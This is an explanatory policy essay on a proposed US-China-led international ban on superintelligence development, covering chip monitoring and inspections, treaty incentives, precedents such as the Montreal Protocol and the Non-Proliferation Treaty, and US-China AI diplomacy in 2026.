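According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 AI chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. A country that cheated on this scale could repeat old work, but it would probably need better methods to get far ahead.

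Investigators could search sales records and electricity use for signs of hidden chips, and question the technicians who build data centres. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The United States and China would each use their intelligence agencies to run their own checks, and would receive everything the technical body collected.

A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country is known to have requested one. If China blocked an inspection, the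 American government would learn something from the refusal, but it would then have to choose between accepting the uncertainty and ending the agreement.

Inspections also can't stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but it would also end most present uses of AI. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is good enough to make destroying them unnecessary. They would let the Executive Council limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock before leaving.

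### Which countries have to join

A coordinated ban has to include the United States and China because their companies lead frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. These estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the present frontier, and getting from there to superintelligence could take longer.

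The countries that make chips matter as much to a ban as the countries that train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips use. Inspectors could track nearly every new chip if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperated. They would also need access to China's chip factories, so an agreement without China would have a gap in its supply controls as well.

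Taiwan could not simply sign an international ban, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities, under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

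Far more countries could host relocated work, as Kazakhstan did for bitcoin miners and Malaysia for data centres. A joint ban would not need every possible host to join as long as it controlled the chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that a US rule issued in November 2026 requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might be diverted. The rule also covers foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It is meant to hold China back, but a joint ban could use similar licences to keep work from moving.

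Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Countries that joined could own chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect this benefit, backed by American and Chinese influence, to bring in nearly every other country. But they acknowledge that powerful states such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if it suits their security and economic interests.

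### Why countries stay outside treaties

In "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994), the economist Scott Barrett explained why environmental treaties attract few members. No world government exists to make countries keep their promises, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose that 20 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 3. If all 20 make the cut under a treaty, each receives 60 and pays 10, for a net gain of 50. But a country that leaves the treaty while the others keep cutting saves 10 and loses only 3, so it is better off by 7.

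Members keep leaving until only four remain. If one of the four left, the other three would each receive only 9 from their own cuts, less than the cost of 10, so they would stop cutting too and the one that left would get nothing. The four therefore stay and gain 2 each, while the 16 outsiders gain 12 each without cutting. In general, if a cut costs c and gives each country a benefit of b, the treaty keeps c/b members, rounded up. If the benefit rose from 3 to 6, membership would fall from four to two, even though the world would have more to gain from a full treaty.

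When AI harms grow steadily with the amount of development, as with cyberattacks, each country would generally like the others to hold back while its own companies continued. This applies less well to loss of control, because a government that believed one uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone would have no reason to leave the ban while everyone else complied. In that case, the ban would more likely fail because some governments doubted the danger or suspected others of cheating, as in the games described earlier.

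Countries that cannot train frontier models could still free-ride on a ban by refusing inspections and renting sites to anyone who pays. They would earn money while other countries bore the burden of keeping the world safe.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

The treaty that protects the ozone layer overcame the problem Barrett described, after several countries had first acted alone. In 1978 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that do most of the damage, from most aerosol sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar restrictions, but the main European producers kept making CFCs for aerosols. World production fell for a few years, then growing use in refrigeration, foam and solvents brought it roughly back to its earlier level by the mid-1980s.

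The aerosol ban still helped to bring about a treaty. American manufacturers feared further restrictions at home that their European competitors would escape, so in 1986 they supported international limits. The same year DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the industrial ones agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to start almost alone. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them.

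In the example with 20 countries, suppose that an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that refuses to trade with it. A country that joins loses 10 and gets back 3 from its own cut, a net loss of 7. It gains by joining only if more than 14 others have joined, so the rule for when the treaty takes effect matters. The example leaves out what members lose by giving up the trade.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

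Acting was also unusually cheap. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, far more than the cost.

A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage over the Montreal Protocol, because many countries could make CFCs but very few can make advanced chips. Refusing to supply chips to countries outside the ban would hurt them more, and be harder to get around, than refusing to supply CFCs.

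The lack of substitutes is an AI ban's biggest disadvantage compared with the phase-out of CFCs. DuPont could sell new chemicals for the same refrigerators, but no AI company has a safe replacement for the more capable models it hopes to sell. Existing models and specialised systems could replace only part of that revenue, so AI companies have much less reason to support a ban than DuPont had.

Governments also expect AI to strengthen their armed forces, whereas CFCs gave no military advantage. The penalty for staying out of an AI ban would therefore have to outweigh both the lost profits and the prospect of a decisive military advantage, and members would need much more confidence in their inspections than the CFC ban required.

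Violations of the CFC ban also leave evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists took several years to detect this violation even with instruments measuring the whole atmosphere, and no similar instrument exists for secret AI training.

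### Threatening China's supply of chips

Trade pressure could also target China itself. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to throttle, since Chinese developers already have too few of them.

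Such a threat works by making refusal less attractive. Suppose that racing with its present supply of chips is worth 50 to the Chinese government, and a pacing deal is worth 45. It will refuse the deal. If the United States can credibly reduce the value of racing to 35, China should accept. But if the deal is worth only 30 because it would leave China far behind, China will still refuse. The terms therefore matter as much as the pressure, which is a difficulty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. The institute says the draft would give up the American technological lead, but American companies could keep using better existing models while Chinese companies could no longer train models to match them.

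The rule of November 2026 shows that restrictions can hurt Chinese companies. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell by 13 per cent in two weeks, led by Alibaba, which had rented American chips through a company in Singapore. However, the United States did not offer to withdraw the rule in return for limits on AI. It issued the rule amid a scandal over chip smuggling and the relationship between the head of Nvidia and an alleged Chinese spy. GZERO Media expected Congress to add further export controls to a defence bill. Once restrictions are law, the president cannot lift them quickly in exchange for a deal.

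China might retaliate instead of agreeing. According to GZERO Media, China responded to Trump's 2025 trade war so effectively that he backed down. Its strongest leverage was its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for cars, electronics and weapons. If each side carried out its threats, both would lose trade, and they would trust each other less just when they needed to admit each other's inspectors.

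Pressure might also make the race more dangerous. A Chinese government that expected to lose its chips might deploy AI too early, like the hostile laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues, or take greater risks over Taiwan. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem because they applied to all non-parties and ended when a country joined. A threat against China would be safer if the American government said exactly what would end it and accepted the same limits.

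### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual precedent for controlling a dangerous technology worldwide. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

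Critics can reasonably object that a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate four failures, or even one. Scher and colleagues agree. They compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a large nuclear war, so they make their draft stricter. Members would have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop such projects anywhere. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work using "other means at their disposal", presumably including sabotage and military force.

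That might be enough to stop a small country whose data centres depend on imported chips. It would be much less useful against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Between those two, the agreement would depend mostly on each government's fear that if it resumed development, the other would too.

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Until then, inspectors had mostly visited sites that governments declared. In response, the agency adopted a stronger model agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need that power from the start, because a secret computing cluster would be easier to build than a uranium-enrichment plant.

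### Power and lost benefits

Another objection is that the body enforcing a ban could become dangerous. It would know where the world's AI chips were and monitor many of the people who understood them, and the Executive Council might be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers. They reply that without an agreement, the first company to build a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unmatched power. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

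This reply is strongest if superintelligence is coming soon and somebody will be able to control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the agreement would create surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen for a long time. Shared control would also mean control by the United States and China, at least at first. Each could veto decisions that harmed it, but other countries could not.

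A ban would also delay the benefits of more capable models, such as a faster search for new medicines. People who died during the delay would lose the most. The draft reduces this loss by allowing existing models and specialised research, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The benefits of better general-purpose models would still be lost. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the danger at one in 100,000 would think the ban gives up far too much.

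They also say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be long enough. A shorter agreement would require members to give up less and would have less time to weaken. But members would have their chips ready when it ended, so the compute overhang would be a greater problem.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI since at least September, when their teams covered it during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue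 amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents, but that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. It is unclear whether officials have held a formal session since. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. None of these aims would limit how much AI training either country does.

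Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that AI should not be allowed to take major military action on its own. This extends Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves developers free to make it more capable.

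On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anyone to control or stifle AI. He also called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His government therefore accepts talks about specific dangers but rejects an international limit on development.

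The Chinese government sounds more willing to cooperate. According to the official account of the Shenzhen meeting in the state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. But he did not propose to stop or slow development. He has also promoted open-source AI for developing countries, and told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". If Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of their best models, a later ban could not recall those weights.

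The dispute over chips continues alongside these talks. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident channel could be a first step if both governments used it to report serious accidents promptly. The next stages would be much harder, because neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres.
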